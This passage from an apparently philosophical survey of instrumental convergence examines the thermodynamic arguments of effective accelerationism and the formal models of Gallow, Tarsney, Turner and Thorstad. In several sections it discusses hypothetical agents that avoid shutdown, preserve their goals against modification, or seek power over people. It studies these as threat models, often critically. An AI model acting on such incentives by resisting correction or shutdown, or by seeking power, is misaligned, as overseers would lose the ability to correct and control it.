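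If reaching II releases 2 more units of heat than reaching III, and the outcomes are otherwise the same, II is about 7.4 times as likely as III. If high barriers also lower ln R for II by 3, III becomes about 2.7 times as likely as II.

Intuitively, an arrangement that absorbs energy from the outside force can get over barriers that would otherwise stop it. Once it has released that energy as heat, it can't use the same energy to go back. Over time, the matter should accumulate changes made while it was absorbing energy well, and may come to look as if it had adapted to the force. England called this dissipative adaptation, and it doesn't require any part of the system to reproduce or have a goal.

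Some simulations fit this picture. Kachman, Owen and England (2017), in *Self-Organized Resonance during Search of a Diverse Chemical Space*, simulated particles that could react with one another while a force pushed them back and forth. The particles formed structures that resonated with the force and absorbed extra energy, which helped to stabilise them. Horowitz and England (2017) simulated networks of chemical reactions in which only rare combinations of concentrations allowed strong external driving. In the long run, the networks tended towards states finely tuned to extremes of that driving.

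Systems can also settle into structures that absorb less energy. In a review, *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life*, Marsh (2022) reports that Kachman and colleagues found a case in which the final structures absorbed less energy than the earlier ones. Loose spoons on a rattling trolley behave similarly, jumping about until they settle where the rattling hardly moves them. The term Ψ covers heat released on the way to an outcome, so a high value doesn't mean that the result will keep using a lot of energy. England has acknowledged this, noting that the most likely result may be a pile of broken shards.

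Marsh also reports a referee's objection that a path that absorbs energy is more likely than its own reverse, but not necessarily more likely than other paths from the same starting point. For example, a ball is more likely to roll down the north side of a hill than up it, but we can't infer from this whether it will roll north or south.

Driven systems may even be pushed to use less energy. *A Drive towards Thermodynamic Efficiency for Dissipative Structures in Chemical Reaction Networks* describes model reaction networks with a pressure towards efficiency, and suggests that similar pressures may have shaped early biochemistry.

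### The effective accelerationists' argument

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a movement to speed up technological progress, including in AI. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (2022), a founding text by the pseudonymous Jezos and bayeslord, bases the case for this on England's work on dissipative adaptation. Jezos and bayeslord infer from that work that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy and turns it into entropy.

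Supporters of effective accelerationism (e/acc) see a single process at work from chemistry to economics. In their view, life replicates because more copies consume more free energy. They treat evolution as a special case of the same principle, and intelligence as a faster one that lets organisms recognise patterns that lead to resources. They regard companies and states as larger organisms that compete for resources, and capitalism as a form of intelligence that directs energy towards the growth of civilisation. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* describes the movement's aim as following the "will of the universe" towards larger and smarter civilisations, and says that e/acc has no particular allegiance to biological life.

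This account has some appeal because plants, animals and cities have each tapped energy that earlier arrangements of matter left unused, and people today use far more energy than their ancestors did. Jezos and bayeslord also argue for free markets on grounds that don't need thermodynamics, such as the difficulty of centrally controlling a complex society with incomplete information. But the claim that the universe favours growth and intelligence depends on the physics.

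### From a bound to a tendency

Even if we set Kolchinsky's objection aside, England's inequality for replicators can't support the claim that thermodynamics favours systems that capture more energy. It gives the least entropy that a given kind of growth must produce, but we can't infer from that minimum how much of that growth will occur.

Dissipative adaptation is the better basis because it compares how likely different outcomes are. However, *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, an essay that accepts England's derivation but criticises e/acc's use of it, points out that the theory is about systems with an outside source of useful energy. The Sun supplies the Earth with such energy, but as far as anyone knows, nothing outside the universe supplies energy to the universe as a whole.

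Even on Earth, more life doesn't necessarily increase dissipation. The essay imagines a tree and its soil inside a barrier that only radiation can cross. The tree turns sunlight into sugar and eventually into heat, but bare soil would turn the same sunlight into heat directly. The comparison isn't exact, because a dark forest absorbs more light than pale sand. But black asphalt also absorbs more light than sand, and that is no reason to expect sunlight to produce asphalt.

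Mercury, a larger example, is smaller than the Earth but closer to the Sun, so it receives and gives off roughly the same total amount of solar energy, yet it has no life. England's theory allows for this, because the other terms in the equation are very different for the two planets. Those terms depend on the chemistry, so a scientist would have to study in detail which reactions are possible on each planet to estimate them. The equation is therefore little help in predicting where life will appear, and even less in predicting where civilisations will.

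If the universe did favour entropy above all, intelligent life would be a poor way to produce it. Black holes contain vastly more entropy than all the stars together. According to the essay's calculations, throwing nutrients into a black hole of realistic size would produce far more entropy than letting bacteria grow on them.

### From driven matter to agents

Even if driven matter tends to form structures that absorb more energy, it doesn't follow that an agent made of such matter will try to get more energy. The tendency is about which structures are likely to form, whereas an agent's choices depend on its goals and knowledge.

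A coffee robot might choose between a flat route that uses 500 joules and a steep one that uses 5,000. If the routes are otherwise equally good, a robot whose goal is to deliver coffee has no reason to take the steep one, and if it needs its battery for later deliveries, it has a reason not to. Taking the route that dissipates less energy breaks no physical law. The robot would seek more energy only if that served its goal. This is the ordinary argument for instrumental convergence, and thermodynamics adds nothing to it. A system under a causal entropic force, by contrast, would seek more varied futures by definition.

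Living things also show that a system can persist by using little energy instead of capturing more. Some bacteria survive bad conditions as spores, which can remain dormant for years with almost no detectable metabolism. Microbes deep under the seabed live on a tiny fraction of the energy their relatives use in a laboratory. Sloths have some of the lowest metabolic rates of any mammal, which suits their low-energy diet of leaves.

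A defender of Lotka could reply that a spore is waiting to feed again, and that its lineage captures more energy in the long run because it waited. This reply works well for spores but less well for sloths, which live slowly all their lives. Lotka's claim was about the total flow of energy through the living world, which can rise while many species live on very little. Similarly, a civilisation's energy use could grow while most of its AI systems sought no more than they needed for their tasks.

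Selection among firms or AI systems might still favour those that acquire more energy, but that depends on what the competition rewards. A market in which electricity is expensive may reward a system for using less.

### From a tendency to a recommendation

Even if energy use does tend to grow, it doesn't follow that people should promote that growth. "The predictive power of dissipative adaptation" compares the tendency with infant death, which was common throughout history but which people still worked to prevent. The essay adds that someone who falls out of an aeroplane can't choose whether to obey gravity. Nobody needs to promote growth if it is inevitable, and if people can slow or redirect it, they need a reason besides physics to decide what to do.

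Jezos and bayeslord do offer such reasons, including the value of intelligence and consciousness and the benefits of new technology. Those values don't always favour the future that captures the most energy. A machine that covered the Earth in solar panels to make paperclips would capture a great deal of energy, and might displace everyone who cared about anything else in the process. If physics did push matter towards capturing energy whatever the consequences, there would be more reason to worry about such machines.

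They reply that intelligent systems without consciousness would be at a "thermodynamic/evolutionary disadvantage" compared with conscious ones. They do not derive this claim, and none of the four terms in Perunov and colleagues' equation refers to consciousness.

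## What randomly chosen goals would lead an agent to do

Physics doesn't determine what an agent will choose, because that depends on its goals. Gallow asked how much we could predict if we knew nothing about those goals, and Tarsney took up the same question partly in response. Both consider an agent that maximises expected utility and has randomly chosen final goals.

### Drawing goals at random

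Gallow represents final goals by giving a utility to every possible world, meaning every complete way that history could go. An agent that wants the Nike logo on the face of the moon gives high numbers to worlds where the logo is there. To express complete ignorance, Gallow draws the numbers at random, on three conditions:

- We expect the same number, on average, for every world.
- The chances are symmetric around that average, so a number 2 above it is as likely as a number 2 below.
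- The numbers are independent. Learning how much the agent likes some worlds tells us nothing about how much it likes others.

Under these conditions, if two acts have different expected consequences, random goals make the first better than the second exactly half the time. This is because any set of goals can be reversed, so that each world is as far below the average as it used to be above it. The reversed goals are just as likely as the originals, and they reverse every preference between acts. An agent with random goals is therefore no more likely to prefer taking over the world to making a cup of tea than the reverse.

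Another choice is how much detail a world includes. Suppose a drinks machine has buttons for coffee, tea and cocoa, and a fourth that picks one of them at random. If a robot cares only about which drink comes out, the fourth button can never be better than all the others, because one of them gives the robot its favourite for certain. But if the robot also cares about how it got the drink, it might prefer the fourth button because it enjoys the surprise. Gallow calls the first kind of decision "small world" and the second "grand world", and mostly assumes the second. A machine that wants to calculate the digits of pi may not want to stop calculating to take people apart for their atoms, and a small-world model could leave that preference out. In a grand-world decision, two different acts never lead to the same world, and for every act there are infinitely many goals that make it the best.

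### Acts that leave less to chance

Although random goals treat any two acts alike, one act can still be more likely than another to be the best of three or more. Suppose that the numbers for all worlds come from the same bell curve. The expected utility of an act is an average over the worlds that might follow from it, and an average of many random numbers usually falls near the middle. An act with a certain result may turn out to be wonderful or terrible by the agent's standards, but an act with a hundred equally likely results is nearly always mediocre. The spread of an act's expected utility, measured by its standard deviation, is:

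spread(A) = σ × √(Σ P(world, given A)²)

Here σ is the spread for a single world. The square root is 1 for an act with one certain result and √(4 × 1/16), or 1/2, for an act with four equally likely results.

In Gallow's example, three acts have chances of about 38, 33 and 29 per cent of being the best. Acts with one, two and four equally likely results would give these figures:

| Number of equally likely results | Spread | Best of the three | In the middle | Worst of the three |
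|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1.00σ | 38% | 24% | 38% |
| Two | 0.71σ | 33% | 34% | 33% |
| Four | 0.50σ | 29% | 42% | 29% |

The act with the certain result is more often the best, but also more often the worst. These effects cancel out when there are only two acts.

Gallow proves that in a grand-world decision with *n* acts, each act has a probability of at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ of being the best, so we can't rule any of them out. This minimum is 25 per cent for three acts and 12.5 per cent for four. It holds because an act has an even chance of beating each rival, and beating one rival makes it no less likely to beat another. In a one-off decision, an act's probability of being the best also can't exceed 50 per cent, because it has to beat every rival and it beats any particular one only half the time.

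Gallow warns that a favoured act, one with a chance above 1/*n*, can still be unlikely. Someone asked to pick a number between one and a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but probably won't say either.

There is also no obvious reason why gaining resources or technology would generally leave less to chance. Gallow suggests that an agent that improves its own reasoning may leave more to chance, because it can't foresee what it will choose once it is cleverer. Eliminating humanity might make the distant future more predictable, but the outcome of the attempt would depend on how people responded.

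### Choices that lead to more choices

Most agents make a series of decisions. In Gallow's game Take or Wait, the agent can take today's prize and end the game, or wait for tomorrow's. Suppose there are ten prizes, and an agent that waits nine times gets the tenth. A randomly chosen goal is equally likely to rank any of the ten first. Getting any of the last nine requires waiting on the first day, so the agent waits that day nine times out of ten.

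That reasoning fits a "resolute" agent, which chooses a whole plan at the start and sticks to it. A "sophisticated" agent instead predicts what it will choose later and uses that prediction to decide what to do first. In this game, it compares the first prize with the best of the other nine, and it also waits nine times out of ten.

The two kinds of agent can behave differently in other cases. In one of Gallow's examples, an agent wants only paperclips. An infallible predictor has already given it 100 if it is going to hand one back at the end. The agent will learn the prediction unless it first gives up 90 paperclips. A sophisticated agent that treats its own choices as evidence about the prediction knows that it will refuse to hand one back once it learns the prediction. So it gives up 90 to avoid learning it, hands one back and ends up with 9. A resolute agent keeps the 90, hands one back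 as planned and ends up with 99. Both kinds tend to keep choices open, but one may do so more strongly than the other.

The bias towards keeping one's final goals works in the same way. Suppose an agent will soon choose between coffee and tea, and a technician offers to change its goals so that it will certainly choose coffee. Accepting leads to one world, with new goals and coffee, while refusing lets the agent choose between two, with its old goals and either coffee or tea. If the values it assigns to the three worlds come from the same distribution, the best world is one with the old goals two-thirds of the time. Gallow considers this the most plausible item on Bostrom's list, though an agent might still do better in some decisions by changing its goals. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require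 goal preservation at all.

### Russian roulette

Gallow argues that a bias towards choices differs from a bias towards survival, even though having more choices often requires staying alive. Suppose an agent can take a safe option, which ends the game with the agent alive, or play a round of Russian roulette, which kills it one time in six. If it survives the round, it faces the same decision again. Most of the available plans begin with roulette, so a randomly chosen goal will usually favour playing.

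If the agent can play only one round, it has two plans, and random goals favour each half the time. If it can play up to two rounds and the values it assigns to the worlds come from the same bell curve, it starts with roulette about 64 per cent of the time. The safe option benefits from having a certain outcome, but not enough to make up for being only one of three plans.

The result seems perverse because hardly anyone has goals like these. In the model, a world where the agent dies in the first round is as likely to be its favourite as any other. The example also ends when the agent takes the safe option, so a survivor has nothing left to do. Suppose instead that there is only one round of roulette, and that an agent that survives, whether or not it played, goes on to make the same long series of decisions. The safe option then leads to as many choices as playing does and leaves less to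 chance, so an agent with random goals is more likely to choose it.

Gallow concludes that for most of the means on Bostrom's list, such as survival and resources, there are some decisions in which random goals do not favour them. This refutes the claim that random goals favour survival in every situation, but they may still favour it in most situations that AI systems will face. Gallow knows of no natural way to assign probabilities to all the decisions an agent might encounter, so doesn't estimate how often each bias would matter.

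### Resources to use later

A reader of *Instrumental Convergence?*, a 2023 draft of Gallow's paper, objected that none of its decisions included anything like gaining resources to use later. The reader wrote that instrumental convergence is about getting into a better position to pursue one's goals, and proposed a model with a million time steps and a world described by a list of 1,000 numbers. The agent can make small changes to these numbers, or spend time improving its technology so that its later changes are larger. The reader expected most random goals to favour improving the technology early.

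Gallow replied that the results covered every possible decision, including this one. An agent might be more likely to choose a plan that begins by gaining power because there are more such plans, but these plans might also leave more to chance, which would make the agent less likely to choose them. Gallow had "no idea" which effect would be stronger.

The reader correctly answered that the result for pairs compares two complete plans, such as a million small changes and one improvement followed by 999,999 larger changes. Random goals could favour each plan equally often, even if nearly all the *best* plans began with an improvement. In Take or Wait, for example, any two plans are equally likely to be the better one, but for nine out of ten random goals, the best plan begins with waiting.

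The reader also suggested a version in which nothing is random and improvements don't change the number of available actions, so neither of Gallow's effects applies. Whether improvements still help depends on what the goals are about. Suppose a robot has three steps to turn a dial. At the first step, it can turn the dial up one notch, turn it down one notch, or fit a longer handle. At each of the next two steps, it turns the dial up or down, by ten notches if it has fitted the handle and by one if it hasn't. The dial ends at −3, −1, 1 or 3 without the handle, and at −20, 0 or 20 with it.

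| What the robot's random goals are about | Chance that fitting the handle is the best first move |
|---|---|
| Everything it does, and where the dial ends | 33% |
| Only where the dial ends | 43% |
| Only where the dial ends, with nearby positions almost equally good | About 67% |

The first row follows Gallow's assumptions. Four of the twelve possible plans involve the handle, so the handle does no better than chance. In the second row, the handle leads to three of the seven final positions. The last row is closest to the reader's model, which allowed the agent to value similar states similarly. All the positions near 0 are then worth about the same. The robot's choice therefore depends mainly on whether that area is better than −20 or 20, which it can reach only with the handle.

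Other readers of *Instrumental Convergence?* objected to the independence assumption, arguing that we should expect an agent to value similar worlds similarly. Gallow asked one critic which distribution to use instead, which is a fair challenge because anyone who says that "most" goals favour resources needs some way of counting goals. A commenter argued that the only non-arbitrary distribution is the one that actual training methods produce. How closely the resulting goals resemble random ones is a separate question.

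### Tarsney's three forms of convergence

Tarsney compares positions instead of complete plans. A position is a point in a decision tree, and its value depends on the lotteries the agent can choose from there. A lottery is a list of final outcomes with their probabilities, such as a 90 per cent chance of coffee and a 10 per cent chance of tea. The agent goes to whichever position offers the lottery with the highest expected utility, and tosses a coin to break ties.

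Tarsney also imposes three conditions on random goals, different from Gallow's. First, shuffling a goal's utilities among the outcomes gives an equally likely goal, as in the orbits of Turner and colleagues. Second, the distribution gives every range of possible goals some probability, however small. Third, the agent almost certainly doesn't value all outcomes equally. The utilities of different outcomes need not be independent.

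A ranking of positions then counts as a convergent goal in one of three senses. In each, the agent has to choose between two positions, one ranked above the other:

- **Weak convergence:** the agent is at least as likely to choose the higher position.
- **Strict convergence:** it is more likely to choose the higher position.
- **Absolute convergence:** it chooses the higher position with probability 1.

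Each of these has to hold for every distribution of goals that meets the three conditions.

### Four ways to have more power

For Tarsney, an agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of lotteries. He makes "wider" precise in four ways:

| Relation | The first position gives more power if it offers | Strongest form of convergence |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | Every lottery the second offers, and others too | Strict |
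| Interiority | Every lottery the second offers, with room to improve on each in every direction | Absolute |
| Permuted inclusion | A copy of the second's lotteries with some outcomes swapped, and others too | Weak |
| Permuted interiority | Such a copy, with room to improve on each lottery in every direction | Strict |

As an example of inclusion, suppose one room has coffee and tea, and another has coffee, tea and cocoa. Each robot has one favourite drink, equally likely to be any of the three. The third of robots that prefer cocoa go to the second room. The rest are indifferent and toss a coin, so half of them go there too. In total, two-thirds of robots go to the second room.

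Interiority is more demanding. Suppose a broken machine dispenses coffee, tea or cocoa at random, whichever button the robot presses. A second machine dispenses the chosen drink half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time. Any robot that prefers some of the drinks to others does better with the second machine. Tarsney suggests that money, energy and computing power can have the same effect, because they improve an agent's chances of success at whatever it tries.

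Under permuted inclusion, an agent's power doesn't depend on which particular outcomes it can bring about. A room with coffee and tea gives more power, in this sense, than one with only cocoa. Random goals favour the first room, but they don't always favour the option that gives more power. Suppose the left door leads to a lottery with a 1/2 chance of coffee, 1/3 of tea and 1/6 of cocoa. The right door leads to a choice of two lotteries. One has the same chances with coffee and tea swapped, and the other has a 1/6 chance of coffee, 2/3 of tea and 1/6 of cocoa. The right door gives more power, but a robot that prefers coffee to tea still goes left. Only robots that prefer tea want the extra lottery, and they would go right without it, so a random goal is still equally likely to favour either door. Permuted interiority avoids this problem because it extends the choice in every direction, including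 ones that draw robots that would otherwise have gone left.

These results support some of the goals on Bostrom's list. A dead agent can no longer affect anything, so only one lottery is available to it. If a living agent could get the same lottery by doing nothing, it has every option a dead agent has, and usually more. The same reasoning applies to free information, because an agent can ignore it and act as it would have without it. Tarsney accepts that both arguments involve some idealisation, and that the argument for resources involves more.

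Tarsney acknowledges that some of these results may look trivial, as Gallow said of power that requires no sacrifice, but replies that they also help us understand agents that must sacrifice something for power. Suppose a robot can use the broken machine now or walk to the better one, but risks having to accept its least favourite drink on the way. A robot that likes only coffee gets it from the broken machine a third of the time and from the better one half the time, so it will accept any risk below one in three. A robot that likes coffee and tea equally but hates cocoa improves its chances only from 2/3 to 3/4, so it will accept only a risk below one in nine. Tarsney shows that, with interiority, any agent that cares about something will accept some small risk.

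### Why power has no complete ranking

All four relations leave many pairs of positions unranked. Most real choices involve trade-offs, in which each option closes off something that the other leaves open. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can give every position a single number such that random agents always tend towards the higher number.

The proof works with any number of outcomes from three upwards. With four, we can use coffee, tea, cocoa and soup. One machine lets a robot rule out a drink, and then dispenses one of the other three with equal probability. A second machine lets it raise the probability of one drink to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others. Suppose a drink the robot likes is worth 1 and any other drink 0:

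| The robot likes | Ruling out one drink | Raising one drink's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Three of the drinks | **1** | 5/6 |
| Two of the drinks | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Only one drink | 1/3 | **1/2** |

The robot in the first row is easy to please and mainly wants to avoid the one bad drink, while the robot in the last row is hard to please and wants the best chance of its favourite. If nearly all random agents are easy to please, nearly all choose the first machine, and if nearly all are hard to please, nearly all choose the second. Tarsney's conditions allow both possibilities, because neither possibility favours any particular drink.

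If a complete ranking places the first machine above the second, it gives the wrong prediction for agents that are hard to please, and if it places the first below the second, it gives the wrong prediction for agents that are easy to please. If it ranks them level, it wrongly predicts even odds in both cases. For example, we could measure power by finding the highest probability the robot can give to getting a drink from each possible set of drinks, then averaging the results. Tarsney mentions this measure as a natural candidate. Both machines score about 0.65 on it, although almost every robot may choose the same one.

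We therefore have to know something about the agent's goals to say which machine gives more useful power. Knowing how many outcomes the agent tends to like is enough, even if we don't know which ones.

### Absolute power

The problem largely disappears if one position offers absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent with absolute power can get its favourite outcome whether it is easy or hard to please, so no other position can be better for it.

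Absolute power is probably impossible in practice, but Tarsney argues that coming close is nearly as attractive. Suppose a third machine dispenses the selected drink 97 per cent of the time and each of the other three drinks 1 per cent of the time. This machine is worth 0.97 to the robot that likes one drink, which can get at most 0.5 from the other machines. It is worth 0.98 to the robot that likes two drinks and 0.99 to the robot that likes three. The robot that likes three can already get 1 by ruling out the drink it dislikes, so it has no reason to switch, and even absolute power would gain it nothing.

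Near-absolute power is therefore most tempting to agents that expect to do badly without it. Tarsney says it will tempt most expected-utility maximisers unless their prospects are already very good or they would have to give up or risk a lot to seek it. If future AI systems have a good chance of gaining such power, convergence may help us predict much of what they will do. It may help little if they live among many rivals, as people do today, because seeking power would then be risky and could mean losing things like a quiet private life.

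The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne suggest strengthening the argument by assuming more about an AI system's circumstances. People might keep destroying AI systems and replacing them with better ones, take the products of their work, and frustrate most of their goals. Cappelen and colleagues argue that a desire for power or self-preservation would then be more likely to end in catastrophe. In Tarsney's terms, such treatment would lower the value of the positions available to a system that doesn't seek power.

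Except in his result for interiority, Tarsney doesn't calculate how much more likely an agent with random goals is to choose the more powerful position, because that requires a specific distribution of goals. He would most like to know how often an agent would seek power when it has only a limited chance of success and failure would leave it much worse off. He adds that even a 50 per cent chance of power-seeking by the first superintelligent agent would be reason enough to worry. Gallow's point that a favoured act may still be unlikely is therefore only partly reassuring.

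He also leaves out agents that intrinsically dislike seeking power. If such agents are possible, no kind of power can be absolutely convergent, because we can't be certain that an agent will accept it. Weak and strict convergence might still hold, since a random agent could just as easily enjoy seeking power as dislike it.

Tarsney also doesn't show that an agent will try to take power away from others. He imagines friends ordering a pizza who are so deferential that they would all accept any topping one of them suggested. Each friend then has absolute power over the pizza, and none has less because the others have it. Power becomes scarcer when people want different things and refuse to give way, but he doesn't work out when gaining it requires disempowering someone else.

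### Where the two models differ

In both Gallow's and Tarsney's models, random goals tend to favour positions from which the agent can do more, though Gallow concludes that the instrumental convergence thesis is "mostly false" and Tarsney that it contains "a non-trivial grain of truth". Suppose a robot can shut down or stay on, and if it stays on, it can do nothing or deliver coffee, tea or cocoa. On Gallow's assumptions, with the value of each outcome drawn from a single distribution, the robot stays on 80 per cent of the time, because staying on leads to four of the five possible worlds. In Tarsney's model, doing nothing has the same outcome as shutting down, which leaves four outcomes. If the robot has a single favourite among them, it stays on 87.5 per cent of the time, including half of the cases in which it would rather nobody got a drink.

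Neither philosopher thinks that this establishes a risk of catastrophe. Tarsney describes Gallow's argument as mainly negative, because it finds a lack of support for convergent power-seeking but doesn't show that agents won't seek power. Thorstad concludes from Gallow's results that an argument for power-seeking needs more substantive assumptions about the agents. Tarsney's impossibility proof suggests the same.

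The largest difference comes from what the goals are about. Suppose the robot must choose between the broken drinks machine and the better one, each with three buttons. In Tarsney's model, every robot that cares which drink it gets chooses the better machine. In Gallow's, coffee from the better machine and coffee from the broken one belong to different worlds, and how much the robot likes one is independent of how much it likes the other. The better machine then has little advantage, because it has the same number of buttons and leaves only slightly less to chance. If the numbers for the worlds come from one bell curve, the robot chooses it about 52 per cent of the time.

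Both assumptions are extreme. Tarsney's rules out a robot that cares how it gets its coffee, although a real agent might object to stealing it or waiting for it. Gallow's allows such preferences but rules out a general liking for coffee, because that would make the values the robot assigns to different worlds with coffee rise and fall together. An agent with that liking would have a reason to choose the better coffee machine, but it might still refuse if that meant taking the machine from someone else.

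## Objections to inferring that agents will pursue what is useful to them

Gallow and Tarsney ask what agents with random goals would do. Other critics question the inference from "power would help" to "agents will seek power". Some criticize the theorems, and others Bostrom's informal argument or particular items on his list.

### From avoiding shutdown to disempowering people

Turner and colleagues' theorems suggest that many agents would have reason to avoid being switched off. Thorstad objects that the argument for catastrophe needs a different claim, that such agents will try to take control from people, and he calls this problem "premise shifting". If we already knew that a machine was trying to disempower humanity, the theorems would help answer the suggestion that we could simply switch it off. But they give no reason to think that a machine would try to disempower anyone.

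Thorstad considers two ways to close the gap. One is to argue that an agent that wants to keep its options open will take as many resources as it can, partly to stop people from closing those options off. Thorstad replies, following Gallow, that disempowering people could also remove options by leaving the agent with fewer others to interact with. An agent may also value its options, but not enough to cause a catastrophe. The other way is to argue that the theorems are already about power, in the sense of being well placed to achieve one's goals. But in that sense, an agent that wants to save the whales or drink green tea also seeks power. We can't tell whether seeking power in this sense threatens anybody without knowing the agent's goals.

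A defender can reply that the ability to switch a machine off is a form of control, so an agent that removes it has already taken some power from people. *The Veto Variable* (2026) treats human override as a disadvantage to the agent whatever its goal, as long as the goal requires it to keep operating for some time. However, the paper concedes that we can't predict what an agent will do from the direction of an incentive without knowing its size. A robot making coffee might work faster instead of disabling its off switch. Disabling one switch is also much less than disempowering humanity, although a machine that expected people to keep trying to stop it might have a reason to go further.

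Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, makes a different complaint about Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, in which agents do take resources from regions where others may live. Thorstad accepts that such a premise might establish the catastrophic pursuit claim, but thinks it is about how an agent weighs one value against another, which philosophers have long discussed without mentioning convergence. This fits the example of the workshop and the meadow, where the agent's choice depended on how much it valued the meadow. The model still adds to the older discussions by showing that caring a little about a region may not stop an agent from taking its resources.

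### Dreamland

A danger that designers could easily remove would be a poor reason to expect catastrophe. Thorstad uses an example called Dreamland to argue that the danger in the theorems may be of this kind. Dreamland replaces the shutdown state in the two-room environment with a network of dream states, each representing something harmless inside the machine, such as counting sheep. An agent in Dreamland can stay where it is or move to any other dream state in one step, but it can never leave the network.

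If Dreamland has at least three states, it contains a copy of everything the agent can do in either room, with one state matching the room's entrance and two matching the states beyond it. The theorem that favoured the right room over the left then implies that entering Dreamland is optimal at least as often as entering either room, at every discount rate.

The margin can be very large. Suppose there are 96 dream states, every state has a different reward, and the agent maximises its long-run average reward. With A, B, C and D, there are a hundred states in which the agent might collect rewards in the long run. In 96 per cent of shuffles, the highest of those hundred rewards is in Dreamland, and the agent goes there for good.

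Thorstad argues that either response to this result causes trouble for Turner and colleagues. If they accept it, designers have an easy solution, because they can tell their machines about Dreamland and most of the machines will go there willingly. If they reject it, they will probably say that a sophisticated agent would recognise that the dream states are all much alike, value them about equally, and find a hundred no more attractive than one. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for that answer. But it means we can't predict an agent's behaviour by counting states, and the argument that agents will avoid shutdown relied on shutdown being only one state among many.

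A defender of the inference could reply that the model guarantees that the agent can stay in Dreamland forever, but a real machine needs electricity to keep dreaming, and somebody could unplug it. A machine that wanted to go on dreaming would therefore still have a reason to protect its power supply.

A defender who rejects the result can count the outcomes that goals are likely to distinguish, instead of counting states. If all 96 dream states must have the same reward, Dreamland is in effect a single place to stay. It is then the best place to end up for at most a quarter of reward functions, as shutdown was. This reply seems right, but it assumes that most goals are about differences in the outside world, not differences between dreams, and the theorems don't include that premise.

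### What shuffled goals imply about a real agent

Even if everyone agreed on how to count states, most of the reward functions in an orbit would belong to no actual agent. Thorstad calls the resulting objection "motivational inertness" and illustrates it with an agent that likes being shut down:

| State | The agent's rewards | Shutdown and D swapped | Shutdown and A swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | 3 | 1 | 2 |
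| Hallway | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Left entrance | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Right entrance | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| **Best choice for a patient agent** | **Shut down** | **Go right** | **Go left** |

The full orbit has 1,680 reward functions. For an agent that maximises its average reward, staying on is better under 1,210 of them, shutdown is better under 321, and the two tie under 149. But the agent in the example has the rewards in the first column and tries to maximise those, not shuffled versions of them, so it shuts down.

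The other functions might still matter if the agent could easily have had one of them. On that reading, designers whose machine accepts shutdown have been lucky, because a slightly different training process could have produced one that resists. Thorstad finds this the most natural interpretation of the theorems but rejects it, using an example about crime. Suppose Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. One of the two ways to shuffle these values ranks robbery higher. If we add blackmail at −150 and murder at −500, 18 of the 24 possible shuffles rank a crime highest. But adding crimes to the list does little to make Thorstad commit one. Thorstad similarly expects a superintelligent machine to learn that shutting itself down is better than disempowering humanity, even if its training data and its capacity for moral learning are far from perfect.

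The example shows that the share of an orbit isn't a probability when some process selects goals, but it doesn't show that training selects an AI system's goals as well as upbringing selects a human's. Turner and colleagues' model leaves out training, so it supports neither Thorstad's optimism nor pessimism.

In the 2024 paper, Thorstad adds that existing AI systems can reproduce many human moral judgements, so we can't assume that a more capable system would fail to understand why disempowering humanity is wrong. Thorstad accepts that a machine might understand this and not care, but thinks anyone who expects such a machine needs to argue for it. The orthogonality thesis isn't enough, because it is only the claim that such a machine is possible.

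Thorstad also raises a "wise fool" problem. The machines in these arguments are clever enough to defeat humanity, but theorists model them with simple reinforcement learning, which psychologists use to explain much of animal behaviour but consider badly incomplete for people. This objection is less convincing against the theorems, which are about which policy is best under a given reward function. The best policy is the same however the agent works it out, so more sophisticated reasoning would matter only if it changed what the agent wanted.

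### What it takes to promote a goal

In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin criticises Bostrom's informal argument. On a widely accepted view, an agent has an instrumental reason to do something if doing it promotes one of the agent's goals. If you want to stay dry, you have a reason to open your umbrella, unless it is full of holes. Bostrom's argument therefore needs the premise that acting to acquire extreme amounts of resources promotes almost any goal. Sharadin argues that this premise stops seeming obvious once we define "promotes".

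One family of definitions uses probability, so that an action promotes a goal if it makes success more likely. The difficulty is to say what we should compare it with. Suppose we use the probability of success just before the action. Sharadin imagines an academic, Artie, who wants tenure and is choosing how often to publish:

| Plan | Chance that Artie chooses it | Chance of tenure if so |
|---|---|---|
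| Publish regularly | 88% | 95% |
| Publish now and then | 10% | 75% |
| Never publish | 2% | 0.1% |

Before Artie decides, the chance of tenure is about 91 per cent. If Artie chooses to publish occasionally, the chance falls to 75 per cent, so by this definition the choice works against Artie's goal. That is absurd, because publishing occasionally gives Artie a far better chance than never publishing. Sharadin finds similar counterexamples to definitions that compare an action with doing nothing, or with whatever the agent would have done otherwise.

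Sharadin's solution is to always name the alternative. Publishing now and then promotes tenure compared with never publishing, but not compared with publishing regularly. Reasons are then relative to alternatives too, so a reason that sounds alarming may be harmless. Whatever Brett's goals are, he almost certainly has a reason to cook and eat people rather than cook and eat poison. This is no cause to avoid Brett, because he can usually eat something else.

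Bostrom's premise divides in the same way:

| Claim | Is it true for almost any goal? | Is it alarming? |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring extreme resources promotes the goal, rather than acquiring none | Yes | Only if the agent has no other choice |
| Acquiring extreme resources promotes the goal, rather than acquiring a moderate amount | No | Yes |

If you want a stick of gum from the corner shop, a million dollars is no more useful than one dollar. If you want to belong to the middle class, extreme wealth would stop you. Sharadin adds that we could give every agent, human or artificial, a basic income so that they wouldn't have to choose between extreme resources and no resources.

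The other family of definitions is based on fit, or how closely the world resembles the goal. If your goal is to count all the sand on a beach, each grain you count brings the world a little closer to it. Getting richer doesn't, unless wealth is part of the goal. On this definition, hardly any goals give a reason to acquire resources, but the definition seems too narrow to settle the matter. A robot whose goal is to deliver coffee doesn't bring the world closer to that goal by charging its battery, yet charging is plainly a useful step. Sharadin notes that defenders of fit usually also accept that an action can promote a goal by making success more likely, which brings back the problem of choosing a comparison.

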